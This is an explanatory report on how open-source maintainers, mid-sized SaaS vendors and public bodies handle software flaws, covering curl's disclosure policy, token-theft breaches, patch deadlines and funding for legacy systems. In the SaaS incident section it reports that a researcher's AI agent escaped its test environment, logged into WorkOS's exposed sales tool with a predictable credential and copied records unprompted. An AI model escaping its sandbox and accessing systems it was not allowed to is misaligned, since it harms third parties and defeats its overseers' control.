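curl uses four levels and no numerical scores. It considers how hard the flaw is to trigger, what an attacker needs beforehand and what damage could follow. In the unpacking library, a flaw that any emailed file can trigger in the default settings goes to the front of the queue. One that needs three rare options and an unusual processor can wait for the next planned release. Many of the reports curl now gets are about combinations of options that, in Stenberg's view, nobody is likely to use in practice.

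#### Keeping a secret, then releasing the fix

The curl project now embargoes only high and critical flaws, meaning that the people who know about them keep them private until a fix is ready. Since 26 October it has asked people to report all other flaws in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of reports in recent years turned out to be below high severity, so this removes most of the private work. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help to assess the reports and improve the fixes.

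Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, says that a flaw may be visible in curl's public tracker for several weeks before curl publishes the CVE record, which is when most security tools pick it up. An attacker who watches the tracker can therefore learn of the flaw before an organisation that relies on CVE records. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaw, so he handles only less serious flaws this way.

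This is a reasonable trade for curl, which has a large community that might help. It is less attractive for the two volunteers, because if nobody else works on their library, publishing early tells attackers about the flaws without bringing any help. They could keep medium-severity flaws private for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and handle only low-severity ones in public.

The curl project tells Linux distributions about a serious flaw no more than seven days before releasing the fix. It adds the fix to its public code no more than 48 hours before the release, so that attackers have little time to study it. Maintainers should publish an advisory with the release, stating plainly that it fixes a security flaw and naming the affected versions. If a flaw is bad enough, they should release the fix without waiting for the planned date.

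#### Saying no

A project can reject a report as a security issue without dismissing it entirely. curl labels rejected claims as having no security severity and treats the real problems among them as ordinary bugs. Anyone who disagrees can ask for a reassessment but must make a convincing argument. Volunteer maintainers could handle most cases with a saved reply that quotes the relevant line of the policy.

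Refusing a CVE record is harder. The curl project can issue its own records, and *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how it refuses them for flaws it considers too far-fetched to rate even as low severity. But a reporter can appeal within the CVE programme. If the flaw is real, somebody else may issue the record anyway, which is why curl decided against dismissing all low-severity flaws. Stenberg found the authority to issue records easy to run, though curl already had a working process for handling reports when it applied.

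Each of these steps tends to fail in a recognisable way:

| Step | Usual failure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | It doesn't say what counts as a flaw | Reporters keep describing documented behaviour |
| Limits on intake | People send reports to several places | Two maintainers check the same flaw, or nobody does |
| Test and patch | Maintainers accept a patch without understanding it | A new report describes nearly the same flaw |
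| Severity order | Maintainers work through reports by date of arrival | A serious report is waiting while minor ones get fixed |
| Embargo | It has no end date | A finished fix sits in private for weeks |
| Release | The fix goes into the code without a labelled release | Distributions still ship the old version months later |
| Saying no | Weak reports stay open because closing them feels rude | The number of open reports grows even in quiet weeks |

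### Which step the available help relieves

Most of the new help for maintainers goes toward finding flaws, the step where they need it least. The clearest example is OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers findings without human review, so they have to validate the findings themselves. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic (2026) explains that it did not have enough people to do this validation.

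Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to go further. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, and they can pause reports or leave. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day publication deadline. These are good terms for a project with time to spare. The two volunteers should fix what they already have first, and might not be eligible anyway, because Anthropic chooses established projects that matter to infrastructure and security. Even curl may leave if the findings stay as trivial as the first 45.

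Credits for AI models can help with any step, provided somebody has time to use them. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. A maintainer could use a model to remove duplicate reports, draft an advisory or write the first version of a patch. The worked example had the most to gain from help with patches. But credits can't pay for a volunteer to take time off work. Before the fund, Anthropic had donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, about a ninth of what it now offers in credits.

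Of that $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to its security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. If a developer costs $100,000 a year, the $4 million would employ 40 developers for one year, or one for every 17 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws. Foundations can help more projects with the same money by sharing staff among them. For example, Apache's security team reviewed the threat models, work that each project would otherwise have done alone or, more likely, skipped. Shared staff could also check reports and prepare releases for small projects, though somebody who knows the code would still have to approve the repairs.

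Some of OpenAI's and Google's tools only find bugs, while others also propose fixes. Codex Security contributed to the hundreds of fixes that curl made before Mythos, so it does find real bugs, and it also suggests repairs. Google has long run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs malformed input to make them crash, and OSS Scanner follows its model. Google's newer CodeMender writes patches, which should save maintainers more time than another list of findings. How much time depends on how often they can use a patch without rewriting it, and curl's experience with Anthropic's patches suggests that they usually can't yet.

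Public money can pay for maintainers' time. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds work on open-source software that many others depend on, including maintenance that no company wants to pay for. If a grant paid one of the two volunteers for a day a week, the pair would have 18 hours instead of ten. That would cover the 12 hours they need when reports come with good tests and patches, but not the 26 they need when reports come with neither. Grants take time to arrange, so they are better for a lasting rise in reports than for one bad month. A support contract with a company that uses the library can also pay for maintainers' time, and such contracts already let some of curl's developers work on curl full time. EU product law may give more companies a reason to sign one.

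Another kind of help tries to prevent reports altogether. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Each proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

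A proof that the unpacking library never writes outside its own memory would rule out the flaw with the false number and every other flaw of that type. The volunteers could then close reports of such flaws by pointing to the proof. But a proof covers only the property proved, under the conditions assumed. One of the new proofs, for example, covers only single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size. A proof with those limits would not rule out flaws that appear with a larger file, or in a program that unpacks several files at once. The volunteers would also have to update the proof whenever they changed the code it covers, and would probably need AI to do it. For a small library that reads files from strangers and rarely changes, this could still save more work than any scanner. A project like curl, with 176,000 lines of code and many options, would have to start with its most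 exposed parts.

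## How mid-tier SaaS vendors can protect many customers with a small security team

The expense-claims company can update its product for every customer within a day, and its engineers can usually restore the old version within minutes if the new one causes trouble. But an attacker who gets into the same servers can reach every customer just as quickly.

### How one break-in reaches many customers

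A SaaS vendor's customers usually share servers and often a database. The software checks which customer is making each request, and one missing check can expose a company's records to outsiders. The vendor also gathers data that customers would otherwise keep in hundreds of separate places, in this case including receipts, bank details and employees' home addresses.

The vendor may also hold access tokens. When a customer connects the expense product to its accounting system, the accounting system issues a token, a secret string that lets the product read or change records without a password. Anyone who copies the string can do the same. If 400 customers have made this connection, a thief who steals the tokens can enter 400 accounting systems without attacking any of them directly. Two-factor login doesn't help, because the customer passed that check before the accounting system issued the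 token.

### Five incidents, and what they show about AI

| Vendor or product | How the intruder got in | Dates | Known reach | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | 8–18 August 2025 | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Not shown |
| cPanel | Flaw in login handling | From 23 February 2026, fixed 28 April | About 44,000 server addresses probably compromised | Not shown |
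| Klue | Old test credential | From 11 June 2026 | At least nine organisations | Not shown |
| Mittwald | Flaw in a connector for AI assistants | 27 October to 4 November 2026 | 56 customer projects | Suspected |
| WorkOS | Weak credential on an internal tool | 25–30 October 2026 | Data from sales and support systems | Confirmed, by accident |

Drift is a sales chat tool that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used Drift's tokens to export those records and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Google's researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft had indicated that customers who hadn't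 connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for email. Another vendor, Gainsight, lost data through the Drift tokens and later became a route into its own customers' Salesforce accounts (Apostol, *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*).

Klue, which sells information about competitors, had a similar breach in June 2026. Attackers got in with an unused test credential that still worked, then changed Klue's code to collect customers' tokens, according to Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data*. The victims included several cybersecurity companies.

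In the cPanel case, the vendors were hosting companies that had to wait for cPanel to release a fix. They use cPanel to manage many customers' websites on one server. webhosting.today (2026) explains that an attacker could put line breaks in the password field of a failed login to write extra lines into the file that recorded the session. One line gave the attacker full control of the server, and another marked the two-factor check as passed. Attackers had been doing this for 64 days before the fix came out, so even hosts that installed it immediately had already been exposed. Slower hosts then faced a rush of attacks. Attackers compromised one new server, which had no customer content yet, within hours of the advisory.

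Each of the 44,000 addresses is a server that may host many customers. cPanel's owner says that 60 million domains run on its software, but that figure counts the domains at risk rather than those harmed. eSecurity Planet's *cPanel Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Takeover* quotes a prediction that AI will make such emergencies more familiar, which isn't evidence that AI played a part in this one.

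The evidence is a little stronger for Mittwald, a German web host. Its customers could connect AI assistants to their accounts through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and an attacker used a flaw in that server to read their session tokens. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald's managing director inferred the attacker used AI because only seconds passed between some steps. But ordinary scripts are just as fast, and when asked, Mittwald couldn't clearly distinguish AI from scripts, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026).

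AI was definitely involved in the incident at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* reports that a security researcher's AI agent escaped its test environment, found an internal sales tool that should not have been on the internet, and logged in with a predictable credential meant for development. A forensics firm matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs. The agent did not need a new exploit, and nobody had instructed it to attack WorkOS.

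Other vendors have blamed AI with less public evidence. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, attributed the exposure of all its users' password hashes and live tokens to an agentic attack, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). The chief executive of Vercel, a web hosting platform, attributed an intruder's unusual speed in April to AI, according to Trend Micro. They may be right, but a company that has just lost its customers' data has some reason to blame a powerful new threat rather than its own security lapses. Whether or not AI was involved, a small security team's first few tasks are largely the same.

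### A procedure for a small team

#### List what runs, then what strangers can reach

The company needs a list of every library in its product and every service reachable from the internet. Syft, a free tool, lists the libraries in a code base, and Grype, also free, compares them with databases of known flaws. Both miss some things, and neither would have found the tool WorkOS left open or the credential Klue forgot. Someone therefore also has to scan the company's addresses from outside and check internal tools, test accounts and AI connectors by hand.

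Next, the engineers work out which vulnerable code an attacker can reach. The expense product passes uploaded receipts to the unpacking library, so an attacker could reach the flaw by uploading a malicious file. This wouldn't work if only a script that builds the product's help pages used the library. An AI model can trace these paths quickly, but an engineer should check whenever the model concludes that a flaw in an exposed service is harmless.

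#### Set deadlines by exposure

In June 2026 CISA ordered American federal agencies to set deadlines by four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The shortest deadline is three days, according to TechInformed. The order doesn't bind private companies, but a simpler version would suit the expense-claims company:

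| Who can reach the flaw | Attackers already use it | No known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, or any customer | Same day | 3 days |
| Only staff or internal systems | 3 days | 14 days |
| Nobody, because the product never runs that code | Next monthly update | Next monthly update |

Customers belong in the top row because an attacker can sign up as one. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the intruder at Mittwald registered an account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. In August, a second cPanel flaw let a logged-in customer take control of the server's database and potentially reach the other customers on it (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Critical Vulnerability in cPanel & WHM*, 2026).

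Vendors can't leave internal flaws unfixed indefinitely either, because some can turn a small break-in into a large one. In May, intruders at the payment company MyCryptoCheckout (2026) used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to gain full control of a server, then altered customers' account data.

#### Test automatically and release in stages

A same-day deadline is realistic only if most of the testing is automated. The engineers update the library, automated tests upload a few hundred sample receipts, and the new version goes to perhaps 5% of customers. If errors don't rise within an hour, everyone gets it. Otherwise, the engineers restore the old version, which brings back the flaw, so they need a way to switch off zipped receipts until they have a version that works. They should also avoid changing the database's structure in the same release, because that is much harder to undo.

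Automatic updates can also install malicious code. In 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected more than 500 JavaScript packages. An engineer at Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for software companies, installed one of them, and the attackers used credentials it stole to get into the company's code repositories. The expense-claims company could install security fixes immediately but delay routine updates for a week, since somebody may notice a malicious one in that time.

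#### Limit what a stolen token opens

An access token that expires after an hour is nearly useless to a thief who finds it in an old backup. But vendors often also hold refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens and may last for months, so shortening only the access tokens' lifetimes achieves little. A vendor should keep refresh tokens in a separate service that its web servers can't read in bulk, request only the access it uses, and have a tested command that revokes every token at once. Short lifetimes alone wouldn't have stopped the attackers at Klue, who could have kept collecting new tokens for as long as they controlled the code.

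The company's own keys to AI models belong on the same list. Attackers have been stealing such keys to use models at other people's expense, as Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

The engineers can separate customers by configuring the database to return only the requesting customer's rows, so that one missing check in the program isn't enough to expose other customers' data. They can also cap how many records each login can fetch per minute. WorkOS had no such cap on its sales tool, and an employee noticed the unusual traffic only after the agent had finished copying records in bulk.

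#### Scan the company's own code

Library updates don't fix mistakes in code the company wrote itself. Few outsiders will look for those mistakes, since only a small number of researchers have moved from the largest firms' products to other vendors'. The company can look for them itself with an AI model that doesn't require special approval, starting with the login pages, file uploads, separation between customers, and connections to other systems.

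#### Agree who tells customers, and how

A customer whose token has leaked needs to know which token to revoke, which dates to search in its logs and what the thief could have read. The vendor can write most of this message in advance, decide who may send it, and keep a contact list outside its main system. Mittwald had to switch off customer logins during its breach, so customers could not have seen a notice on the control panel. It emailed the affected customers and gave web agencies a text to send to their own clients.

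Klue alerted its customers on 13 June, a day after it detected the breach, but the attackers were already querying customers' systems by then, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026). A vendor therefore has to warn customers before it knows everything. Salesloft's experience suggests that the first warning should describe the widest plausible damage and later updates should narrow it, because customers who are told they are safe stop looking for signs of a breach.

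### A week's triage at a 60-person company

Suppose the expense-claims company's three engineers can each spend 12 hours a week on security, for a total of 36 hours. On Monday, Grype reports 60 different library flaws. The product runs the affected code for 15 of them. Strangers or customers can reach five of those 15, and attackers are already exploiting one of the five. A code scan has also produced 12 findings, and a large customer has sent a security questionnaire. All these numbers and the times in the table are assumptions.

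| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the library flaws | 60 × 6 minutes | 6 |
| Look closely at those in code the product runs | 15 × 20 minutes | 5 |
| Release the urgent fix | 1 × 4 hours | 4 |
| Release fixes for the other reachable flaws | 4 × 2 hours | 8 |
| Check the scan's findings | 12 × 1 hour | 12 |
| Repair the serious ones | 2 × 4 hours | 8 |
| Answer the questionnaire | 1 × 6 hours | 6 |
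| **Total** | | **49** |

The team is 13 hours short. Comparing the 60 flaws with CISA's list of those already attacked takes only a few minutes, so the engineers do that first and release the urgent fix on Monday afternoon. By Wednesday they have sorted the rest and released the other four fixes. The ten internal flaws can be fixed together the following week, and the 45 in code that never runs can wait for the monthly update.

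On Thursday the engineers check only the five scan findings that concern logins, uploads and customer separation, which saves seven hours. An account manager saves them the other six hours by answering the questionnaire from a document they wrote last quarter. If the two serious mistakes are among those five findings, the engineers can repair both by Friday evening.

Seven findings are still unread. Running the same scan every week would add another seven each time, so a full scan once a month makes more sense. The plan also has almost no slack. With one engineer on holiday, the remaining 24 hours cover only the first four rows, and a real break-in would take up the whole week.

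### Whether mid-sized vendors are slower

Black Kite's *Mythos Is Hardening Enterprise Security. It's Also Softening Your Supply Chain* (2026) reports that smaller suppliers take 197 days to detect and 60 days to remediate, compared with 14 and 21 days for large companies. Black Kite sells ratings of suppliers' security, so it benefits if customers worry about supplier security, and the article gives no sample or method that would let readers check the figures. It also doesn't make clear whether "detect" means noticing a flaw or noticing an intruder.

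The comparison has other problems. The large companies' figures mix what they have achieved with what they "will be able to" achieve, and the smaller group combines companies with volunteer maintainers. Black Kite also wrote in May that smaller suppliers would never be able to afford Mythos, but by October those suppliers could apply to use it, and a company with 60 employees could afford a modest scan. The 197-day figure shouldn't be used to estimate exposure.

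Independent evidence is thin and doesn't compare companies by size. In *Measuring Enterprise Software Supply Chain Security using Public Repositories*, Kashchuk and Moore (2025) used Syft and Grype to scan 34,368 public code repositories belonging to some of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Of 3.8 million uses of a library, 11.7% involved a version with a known flaw. Forty-three companies were still publishing code with the 2021 Log4j flaw. Much of this code may never run in a product, and the study includes no mid-sized firms, but the results give customers little reason to assume that a large supplier keeps its libraries up to date.

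The incidents above suggest much faster detection than 197 days. WorkOS took five days to notice the intruder, Mittwald took eight and Klue about one. These examples probably understate typical detection times, because a vendor can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. After the cPanel fix, the number of probably compromised addresses fell from 44,000 to about 2,000 in four days. webhosting.today credits this drop to patching by major providers, so it is weak evidence about smaller ones. Mid-sized vendors may well be slower than large ones because their teams are smaller, but nobody has published a good measurement of the difference.

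### What customers' demands improve

Large customers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's examination of its security controls. Preparing for one forces a small company to write down who has access to what, and helps its engineers argue for money they might not otherwise get. But the report doesn't guarantee much about the company's security on any particular day. Trigger.dev's website links to its SOC 2 material, but *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) reports that in November an attacker reached some customers' environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, and an auditor who sampled that platform could have missed the one tool left behind.

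Demanding faster patching helps when the vendor is causing the delay. A contract that requires fixes within three days might persuade the expense-claims company to automate its tests or train a fourth engineer. But a deadline based only on a flaw's severity score could make the team prioritize a flaw in code that never runs over a less severe one in the upload page. Whatever a contract or EU law requires, a vendor can't install a fix that nobody has written, so no clause would have shortened the 64 days before cPanel's fix.

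Some customer demands mostly shift work or costs to the vendor. If ten customers a month send six-hour questionnaires, answering them takes 60 of the three engineers' 144 hours in four weeks. A single set of published answers would give customers nearly the same information. A clause that makes the vendor pay for a breach gives it a reason to prevent one, but a 60-person company probably couldn't compensate 400 customers at once, so they would still bear most of the loss.

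Asking for evidence about a specific flaw is more useful. After the cPanel attacks, customers whose security rules refer to CISA's list had grounds to ask their hosts for proof of the repair and an account of what had happened on the server since February. A customer can also ask any vendor when it fixed three past flaws, and ask it to demonstrate that it can revoke every token within an hour. These requests take little of the vendor's time if it has done the work, and are hard to answer convincingly otherwise.

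Customers can also limit some of the damage without waiting for their vendor. The Drift thieves searched exported records for passwords and keys that customers had left in them. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search their Salesforce records for such secrets, replace any they find and set sessions to expire sooner. Customers can also refuse to connect a product that asks for more access than it needs.

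## How public bodies can secure old systems on fixed budgets

The council has to wait for its supplier to update the planning system, and the supplier will eventually stop issuing updates. Replacing the system would solve the problem, but the council would need money, a tender and a way to keep handling applications during the change. Schools and public hospitals have similar trouble with old systems.

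### Why old systems stay in use

The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), an audit for the British Parliament, describes legacy systems as outdated but still in use. Their makers often no longer update them, few people know how to maintain them, and they have known flaws.

Yearly budgets and slow procurement keep old systems running. Suppose a council decides in May, one month into its financial year, to replace its planning system. It has no spare money, so it waits 11 months for the next budget. If the tender then takes six months and moving nine years of records takes another 12, the old system runs for 29 more months. If the council had requested the money before it set this year's budget, it could have avoided the 11-month wait.

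Old systems also use up money that could pay for new ones. The British government estimated that it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget in 2019 on keeping legacy systems running. The 2021 Spending Review gave departments £1.3 billion for cyber security and legacy repairs, but from January 2023 some of them significantly cut their security programmes to fund other priorities.

Old systems are harder to replace in services that can't stop. A school can replace its attendance system in the summer holiday, but a hospital has no such break, so it may have to run the old and new systems side by side. This costs more and gives its IT staff two systems to look after.

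### What auditors found

In March 2024, British government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems. They rated 63 of these red, meaning that operational or security problems were likely and would do serious damage. Departments had no fully funded plan to deal with the risks in 120 of the 228 systems (53%).

The government had begun checking departments' most important systems, with outside reviewers confirming the results. These reviews found basic weaknesses in keeping track of equipment, monitoring for attacks and planning a response. But they left out legacy systems, because many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. So the government didn't know in any detail how vulnerable these systems were, or whether departments had isolated them from the rest of their networks.

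In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker. Several departments had vacancies in more than half of their security posts, and 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. Departments blamed the salaries they could offer and the civil service's hiring process. When temporary staff leave, departments may lose their knowledge of undocumented systems.

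The audit excludes local government, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to councils. But it suggests that ministers knew even less about smaller bodies, since departments told the government they lacked the money, staff and oversight arrangements to understand security in the organisations they supervise.

Later in 2025, MPs repeated the one-in-three figure and asked the Cabinet Office to estimate how many vacancies departments needed to fill, according to UKAuthority. In February 2026 the government launched a Cyber Profession, with a new employment package, a training academy and apprenticeships. This may help central departments, but it could make hiring harder for councils that compete for the same people and can't match the offer.

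StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) describes similar worries in American states about unreliable funding and smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. It covers a joint report by NASCIO, which is the association of state chief information officers, and the technology contractor GDIT. The report is weaker evidence than an audit because the people describing the shortage would benefit from more spending.

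### What an attack can cost the public

In October 2023, attackers broke into the British Library. The Library stayed open, but its research services were severely restricted for two months, and readers had no searchable online catalogue until January 2024. A year after the attack, staff were still rebuilding its systems. The Library put the direct extra cost at £600,000 by March 2024, not counting the effects of the disruption on readers. According to the National Audit Office, earlier under-investment in technology and security made the attack more severe.

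In June 2024, an attack on a company that ran pathology services for hospitals in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The trusts could not have prevented this by updating their own computers faster, because the attackers hit the supplier. A hospital can, however, control how much work it can still do while a supplier's system is down.

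Both attacks show how much damage attackers could do to public services without much help from AI, because the best AI models at the time could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

### What American public bodies have lost

American states, counties and school districts used to get much of their security help through the federal government. Three parts of that support shrank at about the same time.

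| Support | Before | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC, a shared security centre | Free, used by more than 18,500 bodies | No federal funding, paid membership |
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | Roughly $300 million a year on average | Expired, with states still distributing leftover money |
| Staff at CISA, the federal cyber security agency | About 3,300 in January 2025 | 2,389 at the last reported count, in December 2025 |

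#### The shared security centre

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) monitors members' networks around the clock, scans for flaws, helps during attacks and warns all members when one of them meets a new threat. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million from MS-ISAC's budget, about half of the total. The rest of the federal money stopped that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC's parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, spent about $1 million a month to keep the services running, then began charging for membership.

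The old arrangement was cheap. If $10 million was half the budget, the centre cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $1,100 for each body that used it, which is too little for a small county to hire someone to watch its network overnight.

What a county pays for MS-ISAC membership now depends on its state. Sixteen states have bought memberships that cover every level of government. California's is free for local bodies to join. Texas bought one for more than 6,000 entities, but it runs only through November 2026, according to GovTech. A Texan school district should therefore check that its coverage continues. Elsewhere, a county can buy its own membership at a price based on its operating budget. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore federal funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026), but MS-ISAC still had no federal money in November.

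#### The grants

The US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program ran for four years and expired in September 2025. States had to direct 80% of its money to local services, so most of the lost funding would have gone to local bodies, including small ones. The House advanced a bill to fund the programme through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local associations asked for $300 million for a single year in June 2026. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress in November to renew the programme.

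Some grant money from earlier years remains. Wisconsin took applications until 30 October from agencies with old or poorly maintained IT. Applicants had to show their need with a vulnerability scan, a past incident, an audit finding or a legal requirement, so a free scan can both find flaws and help a body qualify for a grant. The Wisconsin National Guard, which published the terms, warns that future rounds will require a 40% local contribution, so a county would have to contribute $20,000 to a $50,000 project. New Mexico plans to spend its money on shared services that local bodies can use free until June 2027, while funds last.

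The rules on using grants for MS-ISAC are confusing. In June 2026, federal officials allowed grant holders to buy individual services, such as monitoring or scanning, from MS-ISAC's parent, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. CIS wrote in a separate announcement that grants can also pay for MS-ISAC membership. A county should get its state's grant office to confirm in writing that membership is covered before it commits the money.

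#### CISA's staff

CISA presented the end of the MS-ISAC agreement as a move to direct support through grants, free tools and its own experts. But the grant programme expired that same month, and the agency has fewer experts to send. Its workforce fell by 28% during 2025, according to MeriTalk, and its acting director told Congress in March 2026 that it had fallen further. In a November 2025 memo seen by Cybersecurity Dive, the agency's leaders put the vacancy rate in key areas at about 40%. They promised to prioritise hiring state coordinators and regional advisers, the staff a small county is most likely to meet.

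The homeland security secretary said in June that he wanted to hire about 600 people for CISA, which has no date for reaching that number. Even if CISA had lost nobody since December, 600 hires would bring its staff to 2,989, still fewer than it started with. Until those people are hired, a county can probably rely more on CISA's free tools than on an adviser's time.

### What $100,000 in AI credits buys

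In June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme offering state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models. A smaller body can apply for up to $100,000. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, the credits cover publicly available models and tools for finding and fixing flaws, but not the restricted Mythos models. Participants also get ready-made workflows and weekly training from Anthropic's technical staff.

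At $100,000 each, the credits would reach 150 public bodies, less than 1% of those that used MS-ISAC. The grant programme's average yearly budget was 20 times the whole offer, and its grants could pay for things other than AI.

A $100,000 allowance would pay for 160 scans at the earlier example's price of $625 each, and scans with public models may well cost less. If each scan covered different code and needed 40 hours of checking, as in that example, the checking would take 6,400 hours, or about four years for one full-time employee, not counting repairs.

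A small county would rarely need so many scans, because it owns little of the code it runs. Here is what a county with an old planning system might need, with every cost assumed:

| Need | Cost | Can credits pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A year of AI help with logs, settings and the county's own scripts | $5,000 | Yes |
| One more security employee for a year | $100,000 | No |
| A replacement planning system | $400,000 | No |
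| Running both systems together for six months | $30,000 | No |
| **Total** | **$535,000** | **$5,000** |

The county can use only $5,000 of its $100,000 in credits, and it still has to find $530,000. More credits wouldn't help. The training might, because it reduces the time staff spend working out how to use the tools, but even two hours of training a week takes time that a county with two IT staff needs for other work.

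Credits are much more useful to a body that writes its own software. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a team in the Canadian province's technology ministry scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours, fixed security gaps and built new tools. Anthropic sells the model and published this account, and the number of lines scanned is weak evidence of how much safer the systems became. But Alberta had code it could change and people to change it. An American state with its own developers could probably do something similar, and Anthropic reports that one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours.

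A county may also have a system that falls between these cases, such as a parking-permit form that a former employee built on a database nobody supports any more. The county owns the form, so one of its staff could use Claude Code to understand it, rewrite it and test the result. In this case the credits do save work that the county would struggle to hire someone to do, though someone still has to maintain the new version.

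Public bodies that come to depend on the tools should budget to pay for them once the credits run out. Anthropic offers Claude for $1 a month only to federal bodies, and states and counties pay standard prices.

The Center for Internet Security (2026) began a pilot with OpenAI in September to explore how AI can help state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The pilot could suit small bodies better if MS-ISAC's analysts, who could check the results before passing them on, used the AI for them. It is too early to know whether it will work that way.

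### A central service that scans and chases fixes

The British government has taken a different approach. Its Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of flaw. When it finds one, it tells the organisation how to fix it and keeps track until someone does. In February 2026, the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* gave these results:

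| Type of flaw | Median days to fix, before | Median days to fix, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name flaws | 50 | 8 | 84% |
| Other flaws | 53 | 32 | 40% |

The domain name system turns website names into the numbers that computers use to find each other. A mistake in it can let an attacker send residents to a fake council website. An administrator can often correct the mistake by changing a record, without testing new software or waiting for a supplier, which probably explains why those fixes sped up most. The 40% reduction is the better guide for old software.

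The government's announcement suggests that weaknesses used to go unnoticed for nearly two months, but according to its notes, that time is measured from when the service alerts the organisation, so it excludes any time before the alert. The figures also come from the department that runs the service and have no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A median of 32 days also means that half of the fixes took longer.

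The gain is still substantial. Suppose the service alerts the council on the day a flaw becomes public, and attackers start exploiting it five days later. A 53-day fix leaves the council exposed for 48 days, and a 32-day fix for 27. The service can't shorten the 45 days that the council waits for its planning supplier, but if it recognises the flaw, it can tell staff to take the system off the internet in the meantime. It can't detect flaws in systems that aren't connected to the internet.

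This kind of help also requires little work from small teams. The service resolves about 400 confirmed flaws a month across its 6,000 bodies, an average of one for each body every 15 months. Some large bodies will get many more, and a council may get several at once. But a team of two can handle an occasional confirmed problem that comes with instructions much more easily than 40 unchecked findings from an AI scan.

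British public bodies can sign up through an online form and see their results in MyNCSC, the NCSC's portal. Central government organisations must let the service scan them. Under the UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy*, councils and other wider public bodies should name someone to receive the findings and act on them. A council should also name a deputy, because alerts could otherwise go unread while that person is on leave.

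### An order of work for two IT staff

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which passes on the NCSC's advice to organisations in Northern Ireland, lists five urgent steps: putting fewer systems online, installing updates faster, dealing with legacy systems, strengthening logins and preparing for incidents. The order below puts logins and incident preparation before updates because the council's staff can work on both without waiting for a supplier.

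If each of the two can spend six hours a week on security, they have 156 hours over 13 weeks. The hours in the table are assumptions.

| Work, in order | Hours | How to tell that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| List every internet-facing system and sign up for free scanning | 16 | An outside scan finds nothing that is missing from the list |
| Take systems offline or put them behind a secure login | 30 | Someone at home without an account can't reach them |
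| Require two-factor login for administrators, remote staff and suppliers | 30 | The list of accounts without it is empty |
| Restore a backup and rehearse working without the planning system | 30 | Staff have a working copy and know how many hours it took |
| Turn on automatic updates and record the dates of the rest | 24 | The council can give its median and longest delays |
| Write the case for replacing the planning system | 20 | The budget contains the money and a completion date |
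| **Total** | **150** | |

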